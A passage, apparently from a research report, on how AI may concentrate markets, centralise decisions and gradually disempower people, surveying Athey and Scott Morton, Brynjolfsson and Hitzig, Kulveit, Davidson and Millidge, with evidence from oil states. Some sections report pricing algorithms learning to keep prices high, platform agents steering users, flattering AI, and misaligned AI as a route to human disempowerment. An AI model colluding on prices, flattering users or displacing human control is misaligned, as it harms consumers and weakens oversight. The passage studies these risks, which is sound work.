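| AI | Widen fastest where firms use AI to replace work, and appear in new occupations soon after AI learns to do them |

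## Studying market concentration and the transfer of economic decisions to AI

Even if every worker whom AI displaces finds another job, people can still end up poorer or with less say over the economy, and employment figures would not show either harm. A provider with little competition could charge so much for AI that the countries buying it gain almost nothing. Head offices could take over decisions from local managers, and managers at every level could leave more decisions to AI.

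### The double harm from imported AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how AI could cause a "double harm", in which cheap AI makes displaced workers poorer and a later rise in its price makes them poorer still. With other machines, a higher price usually helps the workers they compete with, because some employers go back to hiring them.

In the main model, a country imports AI from a foreign provider. Once firms in one sector adopt it, they stop employing less skilled workers. These workers all find jobs elsewhere, but each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so wages fall. A moderate rise in the price of AI does not bring the old jobs back, because AI is still cheaper for every firm than hiring these workers. It only makes the firms' services more expensive, and the extra revenue goes abroad.

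Suppose a clerk earns 100 a week and spends 20 on office services, such as insurance, and 80 on everything else. Clerks' wages are the only cost of providing office services. AI then replaces the clerks, who move into care work at 80 a week. The price of everything else stays the same.

| | Cost of one clerk's weekly work | Clerk's pay | Cost of what she used to buy | Share of it she can afford |
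|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| AI at a low price | 60 | 80 | 92 | 87% |
| AI at a monopoly price | Just under 80 | 80 | 96 | 83% |

In the model, a monopolist typically charges as much as it can without losing its customers. The provider charges just under 80 because firms would hire clerks again if it charged more. That ceiling was 100 before AI arrived, but it fell when firms adopted AI and pushed down clerks' wages. Firms then gain almost nothing from using AI, and none of them takes account of the wages it has pushed down or the money leaving the country. The country as a whole can therefore end up worse off than before.

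The first harm occurs only if cheaper services don't make up for the pay cut. If the clerk spent half her income on office services and AI did the work for 10, she could buy 45 per cent more than before AI. At a monopoly price of 80, she would instead be 11 per cent worse off than before AI, and market power would be the whole cause of her loss.

The second harm depends on what happens in the sectors that take in displaced workers. Expensive AI shrinks the office sector, so some of its skilled staff move into care along with the former clerks. If care homes need skilled and less skilled staff in fixed proportions, the skilled arrivals create work for the clerks and may raise their pay enough to cancel the harm. If the two groups can easily do each other's jobs, both groups end up worse off.

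The double harm also requires that the money leave the country, or at least not circulate widely within it. Athey and Scott Morton assume that AI is imported, but suggest that this can also approximate a country whose own AI companies do not share their profits broadly. The double harm could therefore occur in the United States too, if a small group of shareholders received most of the gains.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that an AI firm that cares only about profits and a stable labour market should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, however, charging more would protect jobs only if it made firms give up AI. Researchers could test this by checking whether employers rehire people when the price of AI rises. Lehr and Restrepo also find that a firm that values welfare should price closer to cost, because the efficiency gains far outweighed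 the harm to the distribution of income for every job they considered.

### Measuring market power along the AI supply chain

The most direct evidence of market power is the mark-up, the price of a product divided by the cost of supplying one more unit. If a provider charges 10 for work that costs 4 to run, the mark-up is 2.5. This mark-up does not prove that the provider's profits are excessive, because it must also recover the cost of training the model. An investigator should therefore compare a model's lifetime revenue with its total cost.

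Investigators need to measure mark-ups on chips, data centres, models and applications separately, since a bottleneck in any one of them can keep the final price high. For example, ten developers might sell similar models at cost while all renting computing capacity from a single expensive supplier. Providers can also charge firms both for access and for each use. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist will raise its access fee if its usage fee is capped, and vice versa, so a study that tracked only the price per use could miss much of the cost. High access fees also reduce the number of firms that can afford to enter the market.

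Market shares are easier to obtain but less informative. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71 per cent of the compute it tracks, but this figure does not measure what they charge. A provider with 90 per cent of sales may price close to cost if its customers could quickly switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A better test is how far a provider cuts its prices when a rival releases a comparable open-weight model. Researchers could then trace the effect on, in this example, insurance premiums and the pay of former clerks.

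Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, expects competing models and open models to limit developers' power. But Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that once anyone can download a model, compute and engineering skill become the constraints on using it, and richer users have more of both. A study of open models should therefore measure what it costs a small firm to run one, including staff.

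### Who decides when head office can copy local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers keep buying peppermint ice cream, but cannot pass all such details on to a planner in time. Hayek concluded that the people with this local knowledge should make the decisions.

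*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case because it can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and because it lets the head office process far more of that data.

They compare two ways to run a company with many branches, such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, since she could still use that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. If head office owns the cafés, she has less reason to make the effort, but head office can coordinate them. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership produces more value in total. Once head office can copy it, central ownership is certain to produce more if:

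λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés and K is the number head office can coordinate. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by λ (lambda), and α is the share of the unmultiplied value that a manager could achieve alone. With N = 100 and α = 0.5, central control requires λ to exceed about 3 if K = 50, but only about 1.5 if K = 100. If coordination doubles the value of extra effort, better AI could therefore shift the outcome to central control by letting head office coordinate all 100 cafés instead of 50.

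The model compares total value and gives no weight to whether managers want to make decisions. A manager could keep her job and her pay but lose all discretion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an early example from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

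Their other evidence is also mostly older than generative AI. For instance, the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits the theory, but other advantages of big chains, such as buying in bulk, could also explain it. A better test would be to follow a chain that introduces AI in some branches before others, and record which prices, orders and shifts each manager can still change.

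Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. The head office of a franchise often knows most about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local routine is already written in a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant demand forecasts that only chains could once afford. Goldfarb cites a 2025 experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move both ways, but expect control to centralise where branches depend heavily on one another. They also expect some decisions to stay local because the situation is rare, a signal would take too long to reach the centre, or the law requires a human or the public insists on one.

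Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Which is right depends on what such owners can decide. They are independent if they can change AI supplier and sales platform, but if they rely on one of each, they may have to accept whatever terms those companies set. Researchers should therefore count new firms and ask how many could survive losing their main provider.

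### Whether firms grow or shrink

The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. Buyers have to find suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and check the work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to do much of this very cheaply, which would change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

Suppose a firm can design a brochure in-house for 100, including 20 for managing staff. An outside designer charges 90, but finding and supervising the designer costs another 15, so the firm does the work itself. If AI agents cut the 15 to 3, outsourcing costs 93 and the firm hires the designer. But if AI also cuts the cost of managing staff from 20 to 5, the in-house cost falls to 85 and the firm still does the work itself.

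The second effect could be large. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that AI agents can share information almost instantly, and that developers may be able to design them not to shirk. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all its others. They describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants that operate across many industries.

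Large firms could also lose some of their advantages. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a chapter by Chatterji, Rock and Talamás, who argue that attracting talented staff matters less when any start-up can use equally capable AI. Data, relationships and physical assets then matter more, so some industries may become more concentrated and others less. A national average of concentration could hide both changes, so researchers should track, industry by industry, what firms buy from outside suppliers, how many small firms enter and how long they last.

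### AI agents as buyers, sellers and negotiators

AI agents can also act for people in markets. A shopping agent will sometimes choose something its user would not have wanted. Hadfield and Koh explain that such mistakes do not distort prices in a large market if they are independent and cancel out. But if millions of people use agents with the same bias towards one marketplace, its sellers can raise prices even though no shopper prefers that marketplace.

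Sellers' agents might also keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments, and a study of German petrol stations, in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms stop trying lower prices too soon. Researchers can measure the effect in a simulated market by calculating how far prices move from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. If the competitive price is 10, the monopoly price is 20 and the agents settle on 16, prices have moved 60 per cent of the way.

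AI agents that bargain for consumers could push prices down. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent does not get tired or run out of time, so it could start negotiating a holiday rental more than a year ahead and deal with many owners at once. It could also ignore advertising and avoid contracts that exploit people's mistakes. But firms might respond by making their prices harder to compare. Job applications also take little effort to write with AI, so employers can be flooded with them and struggle to find the right candidate.

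Bargaining can also fail if both sides make their agents too tough. Suppose a seller would accept 80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay 100, so a deal would create a gain of 20 to share. If each tells their agent to insist on at least 15 of that gain, the agents can't agree and the whole gain is lost.

Shahidi and colleagues contrast "bring-your-own" AI agents, which the user controls, with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A platform's agent may have better data and be easier to use, but it may steer people towards the products the platform prefers. A user's own agent can compare platforms, but only if they give it access. Competition between agents therefore depends partly on the platforms' access rules.

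People will also differ in the AI agents they can use. Sharp and colleagues distinguish availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality, and quantity (how many they can run). A tenant with one free agent might have to negotiate with a landlord who runs hundreds of better ones. The landlord's advantage need not grow in proportion to the number of agents, since near-identical agents tend to duplicate each other's work. Cheap agents could also narrow existing gaps, for example by helping people who cannot afford a lawyer to claim benefits or contest a bill.

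Experiments can separate these effects by assigning agents at random. In a simulated rental market, researchers could give some tenants an agent as good as the landlord's and others a weaker one, then compare rents and failed deals. They could also vary whether all agents run on the same model and whether a platform supplies them. Simulated markets leave out much of real life, including new competitors and customer complaints, so the next step would be to offer better agents to a random half of real tenants.

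Some early trials have put AI in charge of real decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an AI model made every key decision for a small shop in 2025. The shop lost money, and the model made some comically bad choices. Such results go out of date quickly, so researchers should repeat these trials with each new generation of models.

### Auditing which decisions firms delegate

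Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm can use AI tools without delegating any meaningful choice to them. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to treat a firm's use of AI as evidence that people have ceded its decisions. They add that comparable worldwide data on which tasks firms delegate, and how often people override AI, do not yet exist. Figures on AI adoption or investment cannot substitute for these data.

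The same purchasing department could use AI in very different ways:

| Use of AI | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information | AI forecasts demand, and a manager chooses what to order | The manager |
| Recommendation | AI proposes an order, and a manager approves it | The manager, if she really checks |
| Fixed rule | AI reorders a product when stock falls below 20 | Whoever set the rule |
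| Open-ended goal | AI chooses products, suppliers and quantities to increase profit | Mostly the AI, within limits that people set |

Approval rates alone cannot show whether a manager checks the AI's recommendations. With the firm's consent, an auditor could plant 50 orders with obvious faults among them and cancel any that the manager approves. If the manager rejects 45, she is still deciding, but if she rejects only 3, the AI is in effect making the decision, even though company policy assigns it to her.

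In hiring, AI may make the important choice before any person is involved. If AI reduces 500 applicants to 5 and a manager interviews those, the firm can truthfully say a human chose the new employee, but AI rejected 99 per cent of the candidates. An auditor should give managers a random sample of the rejected applications and see how many they would have interviewed. For investment decisions, the auditor should similarly check whether the board ever considers projects the AI left out or ranked low.

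Auditors should count decisions and also weight them by importance. Suppose AI makes 9,500 of a firm's 10,000 purchases, at an average of €50, and people make the other 500, at an average of €20,000. AI makes 95 per cent of the purchases but controls less than 5 per cent of the spending.

Firms may have good reasons to delegate more as AI improves. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which letting AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough produced results close to the best. They also describe a model by Zhong that ranks decision-makers by the rate at which they correct errors divided by the rate at which they introduce them. The one with the highest ratio should decide last. If a human reviewer corrects 30 per cent of errors and introduces new ones in 5 per cent of cases, the ratio is 6. An AI that corrects 60 per cent and introduces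 errors in 20 per cent has a ratio of 3, so the human should decide last. If the AI's rate of new errors fell to 5 per cent, its ratio would rise to 12 and the AI should decide last.

An audit should also record who lost control of a decision and who can take it back. When a café chain's AI sets the menu, the branch managers have lost influence, but executives may have gained it if they choose the AI's goals and regularly change its plans. If the executives accept every plan and no employee could write one, the executives have lost influence too.

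## Testing whether people who are not needed as workers lose influence

Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and taxpayers can resist paying. It is uncertain whether people would lose most of their influence if AI took over all three roles. The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, which probably helps authoritarian governments stay in power. Researchers have much less evidence that it weakens established democracies.

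### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Second, these institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation, so whoever runs them has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to take part. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

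The argument has five steps, and each could fail on its own:

| Step | Claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Institutions serve people partly because they need their labour | Labour gives people influence that votes, property and laws would not give them alone |
| Replacement | AI removes that need | AI can replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers as well as office workers, and people find no new source of influence |
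| Competition | Firms and states that keep people involved fall behind | Involving people is costly, and rivals cannot agree on limits |
| Reinforcement | Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse | The harmful links are stronger than the corrective ones |
| Irreversibility | People cannot regain their influence | They notice too late, or no longer have the means to act |

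People could lose influence in this way without any AI system seeking power. Tom Davidson accepts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he thinks the convincing versions of this scenario either leave a small group of people in charge or depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with those of the people it should serve. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

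Assessors should test the claim that most people lose influence separately from the claim that everyone does, because rule by a small group would still disempower most citizens. Davidson objects mainly to the claim that everyone loses influence.

### Whether influence depends on being needed

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed people to pay taxes and serve in armies. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

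Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a related explanation for the spread of democracy in the twentieth century. Motors replaced human muscle, but people still had to process the information that electricity carried. More people therefore worked with information in large organisations, and this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can do the same work, so it could push people back towards hands-on local jobs and leave fewer people in control of large organisations. Myerson describes such predictions as informed speculation.

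People can be needed as workers and still have no political influence. Plantation owners depended on the labour of enslaved people, who had no political rights. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most Black Southerners could not vote until the 1960s. To gain influence from their work, people must also be able to collectively refuse to work and survive the consequences. A historical test should therefore record whether workers could legally organise, as well as how much employers needed them.

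Being needed as workers may also give people less influence today than the argument assumes. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared policy outcomes on 1,779 questions with what different groups of Americans wanted. After controlling for the preferences of economic elites and organised interests, it found that average citizens had almost no effect on the outcomes. If that is right, most Americans already have little influence over policy even though the economy needs their work, so losing that work to AI could reduce their influence only a little further.

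### What the state needs from its citizens

Soldiers and police officers limit what a government can do to its people, because they can refuse orders and have relatives among the public. Repression also takes a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or one employee or informant for roughly every 60 inhabitants (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). An AI system could watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

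A government that uses AI to read everyone's messages may still need police officers to make arrests, and the officers can refuse. Researchers should therefore estimate how many people would have to cooperate for a government to break up a protest, collect taxes and keep the electricity on. If that number fell from a million to a thousand, a ruler would need to keep far fewer people loyal.

Page also describes how AI could strengthen citizens. Since 2016, activists in Brazil have used a program called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, though conventional internet searches helped about as much. But better information is of limited use if citizens cannot act on it.

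Taxes are another reason for governments to care how people fare. Suppose a country with an output of 100 and a labour share of 60 per cent taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. It collects 18 from wages and 6 from capital. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, with an output of 132 and a labour share of 45 per cent, it would collect about 18 from wages and 11 from capital. Total revenue would rise by a fifth, but the share from wages would fall from 75 to 62 per cent. If output later reached 1,000 and wages were only 1 per cent of it, the government would collect far more in total but would hardly need its workers' taxes, which would supply 2 per cent of revenue.

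Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study how governments could raise money as wages shrink. They find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue at first. Later, autonomous AI systems might use much of what the economy produces, for instance to build more computers, and a tax on human consumption would not cover that use. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems. They treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest, so the best rate depends on how much people value the future.

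These taxes could fund the state without giving people any leverage over it. If households live on government payments, a consumption tax only returns some of the government's own money. If people protest by spending less, the government can make up the lost revenue by cutting their payments.

Some writers call this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many political scientists see in oil-rich countries. A government funded mainly by AI has less reason to invest in its people's education and health, because its revenue no longer depends on their work.

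### Living off capital instead of wages

People could lose their wages and still own the machines. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give people the money. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital now. He suggests that the state could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then no longer depend on a yearly decision to redistribute.

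In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit objects that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answers that this is already true. But people who can work can still earn a wage if they lose their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. A single confiscation is therefore more dangerous in a society where nobody can earn a wage.

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owners would keep control even if the state protected their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the government, and industry needed huge investments. They still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries. Millidge gives five reasons why people who own today's capital could suffer the same fate:

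1. The valuable kinds of capital change, as they did from farmland to factories.
2. Investors cannot buy a share of everything, because much of the growth comes from new firms that are not yet on any stock market.
3. Owners cannot capture all the gains from a new technology, because they do not know in advance how much each user will benefit and so cannot charge each one the full amount.
4. Newcomers can reinvest the gains that owners miss, and fast growth soon makes the original fortunes a small part of the total.
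5. Managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would widen if AI ran the company.

Small losses add up quickly when growth is fast. If people's share of all capital fell by a fifth each time the economy doubled, they would own about 11 per cent after ten doublings. This would take 350 years at 2 per cent annual growth, but only 42 at 18 per cent, the eventual growth rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario. People would still be about 110 times richer, because the economy would be about 1,000 times larger. This would be relative disempowerment, and Millidge also expects living standards to rise.

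But the aristocrats lost their position to other people, mostly industrialists. Millidge's first four reasons therefore show that today's owners may lose out, but humans as a group lose only if AI systems can own property or keep what they earn. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to either, since a firm can let AI make all its decisions while a person keeps the profits. A law against AI systems owning property would address most of Millidge's case, but not his fifth reason, because shareholders have little control over a company whose actions they cannot follow.

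Ordinary people may also be unable to buy the assets that gain most from AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that American workers cannot invest directly in the AI company xAI through their standard retirement accounts, but the Sultan of Oman can invest in it. It argues that if AI did all work and fortunes passed intact between generations, only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be likely to prevent extreme inequality. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 lets the public buy shares in one leading developer, but private investors had already received the gains from its early growth.

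### Formal power and AI representatives

Davidson also expects heads of government and the owners of AI companies to keep their formal power, since they could order their AI systems to protect it. Kulveit replies with the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected money that kings could spend, but today the king has almost no say in how the government spends taxes. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the institution while its human leaders just sign what they are given. If the AI systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be closer to a dictatorship.

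The example is weaker than it looks because, as another reader replied to Kulveit, English kings lost their power under threat of force. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and its allies later drove out James II, so later monarchs had good reason to give way. Better evidence for Kulveit would be cases where officials lost control of an institution without any threat, because staff or procedures gradually replaced their own judgment.

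AI could also help people defend their interests. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders that they were losing control, and Davidson suggests that every citizen could have an AI that represents them politically. Kulveit answers that states and corporations will have AI too, and can afford more of it. At present, a company's best lawyer is a person, so someone who sues the company has a chance of outwitting that lawyer. If both sides used AI, the company could pay for a stronger model and run it for longer. It could also give all its AI systems the same goal, while citizens' AI representatives would have millions of different goals.

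Kulveit still thinks AI representatives would help, but not enough unless the state protects its citizens' influence. Under one proposal, the government would give everyone an equally capable AI representative, and all the representatives would debate in a vast assembly. This would stop the rich from buying better representation, but only a government that already wanted to share power would set it up.

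A simulated rental market like the one in the previous section would show how much one side gains from having a better agent. To test whether coordination helps, researchers could simulate a planning dispute in which AI agents for 1,000 residents negotiate with a property developer's agents, and see whether the residents do better when their agents form a few large groups.

The market might not supply truthful AI advisers at all. Davidson, building the best case he can for gradual disempowerment, imagines that customers prefer AI that flatters them and that companies stop selling models whose warnings make the companies look bad. He considers this scenario coherent but not very likely, because AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it and because developers' staff would want the truth.

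### Competition and the dispute over handing decisions to AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that review their AI's decisions closely to lose to firms that do not. Governments also tax and regulate human labour heavily, through income tax, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI faces few comparable costs. The pressure to cut human review depends on how much it costs. If review raises costs by 5 per cent, a software company with high profit margins can afford it, but a supermarket with a 2 per cent profit margin cannot, unless the law requires its rivals to do the same.

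No government can impose such a law on rival states. Davidson thinks that the leading states and companies could still agree on limits, because they are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and none of their leaders wants to lose power. But he says an agreement could fail because each country would need to inspect the other's AI systems, including their code and training data, and neither would let the other's inspectors or AI see its secrets. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for life and left AI in control afterwards.

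In November 2026, AI executives publicly disagreed about whether such a handover would be desirable. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

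*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

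This distinction does not answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people can hand over government one task at a time, such as choosing which tax returns to audit, ranking applicants for public housing or drafting a regulation. A government that gave all such tasks to AI would have delegated much of the work of governing, even if no minister ever decided to let AI govern.

Public statements are also weak evidence of what companies will do when human control becomes expensive. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". An assessor could test every developer for this, including Anthropic, by recording which decisions it reserves for people and whether it still does so after a competitor stops. OpenAI has at least assigned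 a small team, announced in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), to study how free societies should change to preserve individual rights and agency.

Part of the dispute is about values, which evidence about influence cannot settle. Davidson argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Millidge's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, goes further and compares AI systems to children who may deserve to inherit the future.

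### Whether losses spread and become permanent

Companies can turn economic power into political and cultural power, as the tobacco industry did for decades through lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues add that trying to repair one loss can cause another. For example, government payments that replace lost wages give the government leverage over the people who depend on them.

They also argue that culture could become more dangerous. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Davidson thinks people would still limit this as consumers, because they would have the money and would avoid culture that visibly harms them. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want. His example is anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence the opinions of Elon Musk,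 the world's richest person.

Even if losses reinforce one another, they do not have to continue without limit. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale, which causes them to lose 5 points of political influence, which causes them to lose another 2.5 points of economic influence, and so on. The total loss approaches 20 points. If each loss instead caused a slightly larger one, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give examples of these links but do not measure how strong they are, so it is unknown which case is closer to reality.

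Davidson thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, because these changes are slow enough to give people time to respond, with better evidence than they have now and with help from AI. But delay is risky if people lose the means to respond before they feel any harm. Living standards might keep rising even as automated police make protest less effective and firms stop training people in work that AI is about to take over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People would then find it hard to take back control even if the law allowed it.

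### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its money from resource income, such as oil exports, rather than from taxes on its citizens' work. In theory, a government that does not need taxpayers has less reason to let them vote on how it spends money. It can also buy the support of powerful groups and pay for a strong army.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were more authoritarian, and this was also true outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations:

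- **Rentier effect:** low taxes and government favours reduce the demand for democracy.
- **Repression effect:** the government spends its revenue on security forces.
- **Modernisation effect:** growth based on oil does not bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy.

Only the first two apply easily to AI. The modernisation effect concerns societies that have not yet modernised, but most rich countries already have educated populations and long experience of elections.

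*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argues that comparisons between countries are misleading. If a kingdom was authoritarian for centuries before anyone found oil there, researchers who compared it with a democracy that has no oil would wrongly attribute a much older difference to the oil. Authoritarian rule could also be the cause of oil dependence, since it may drive away other industries.

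Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that begin in 1800. In an earlier draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties.

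Andersen and Ross respond that the effect depends on who gets the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the income from oil in developing countries. Oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only after governments gained control of that income, so data from earlier decades would hide the effect. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) concludes that the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable is robust.

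The two sides also emphasise different outcomes. Imagine two dictatorships that both score 2 out of 10 for democracy. One has no oil and rises to 8 after a revolution, while the other has oil and stays at 2. A graph of the second country would show no change, even though oil may have prevented a transition. This difference in emphasis cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Haber and Menaldo also used statistical models that could detect the gap between two such countries.

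Oil revenue has probably helped dictatorships survive since the 1970s, but that does not show that citizens lose rights they already have when their government stops needing their taxes. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. The evidence from oil is therefore weakest on whether citizens of democratic countries would lose existing rights, which is the question that matters most for AI in those countries.

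Oil also differs from AI in ways that could make the effect of AI either stronger or weaker:

| | Oil | AI | Likely effect of AI compared with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for people | The state still needs soldiers, officials and most other workers | AI may replace these people too | Stronger |
| Repression | Revenue pays for police and informers | AI can also do much of their work | Stronger |
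| Reliability of revenue | Prices fall and reserves run out | Revenue may keep growing | Stronger, because the government has fewer crises in which it needs public support |
| Who gets the money first | Often the government | Mostly private companies in a few countries | Depends on taxes and ownership |
| Existing institutions | Many producers were not democracies when they found oil | Many of the countries that use AI most are established democracies | Weaker in those democracies |

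The fourth row could reverse the comparison for some countries. A government with no AI companies to tax might become poorer and need its remaining taxpayers more than before. Its citizens would then have more leverage over a weaker state.

Comparing regions within a democracy leaves fewer other differences to account for than comparing countries. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Researchers could compare how closely state spending followed public opinion before and after these changes, using similar states as a comparison group. They could also study 2016, when the governor cut the dividend by about half, to see whether residents who had paid no state income tax could still punish politicians for an unpopular decision. Because federal law protects Alaskans' rights, these studies would test whether the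 state government became less responsive to residents, but not whether democracy itself would weaken.

### Further tests

If governments extend the vote because they need soldiers, they should do so during or soon after large wars. Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam draft. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without needing them as soldiers. A fair test would cover every country that fought a large war, including those that conscripted millions of people without extending the vote.

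Cases where a state stopped needing people are more relevant to AI. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and Germany in 2011, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that rights disappear when the need that produced them ends. However, both states still needed people as workers and taxpayers. Researchers should also look for subtler changes, such as whether veterans' benefits or spending on young men's health fell after the draft ended.

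People may also lose influence when they pay a smaller share of taxes. Prussia gave richer taxpayers more weight in its elections until 1918, so most men could vote but had little influence. Researchers could test this in places where a few companies came to pay most of the taxes, such as mining towns, by checking whether local councils began to side with the companies more often when companies and residents disagreed.

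Strikes show more directly what happens when employers need fewer workers. In 1983, more than 600,000 American telephone workers went on strike, but automatic exchanges and managers kept most calls going. In 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers won a pay rise of around 62 per cent over six years after a three-day strike, because ports could not operate without them. Automation can therefore remove most workers' bargaining power while a few whose work is still essential keep theirs or gain more.

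Researchers could test whether workers lose influence as they become less needed by following similar factories or ports that automated at different times. For each strike, they would record how much the employer still produced, as a share of normal output, and what the workers won, including any say over schedules or new machines. If workers do lose influence this way, employers should concede less as they become able to produce more without the strikers. Researchers would also need to count the strikes that workers never called because they expected to lose, perhaps by asking union officials.

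Groups whose labour nobody needs have sometimes gained rights. In 2018, Spain restored the vote to about 100,000 people with disabilities whom courts had barred from voting. Economic need cannot explain this, so moral beliefs and campaigning must be able to protect people whose work is not needed. But these groups had relatives and supporters among a working majority, which would not exist if AI replaced nearly everyone's labour.

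Comparing children with pensioners could help to show whether votes protect people who are not needed as workers. Most people in both groups do no paid work, but only pensioners can vote. If governments in financial trouble cut spending on children more than pensions, even in countries where the public says it values both equally, this would suggest that votes do protect people. It would be stronger evidence because children are future workers, which gives governments an extra reason to invest in them.

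## Measuring how AI use affects judgement and skills

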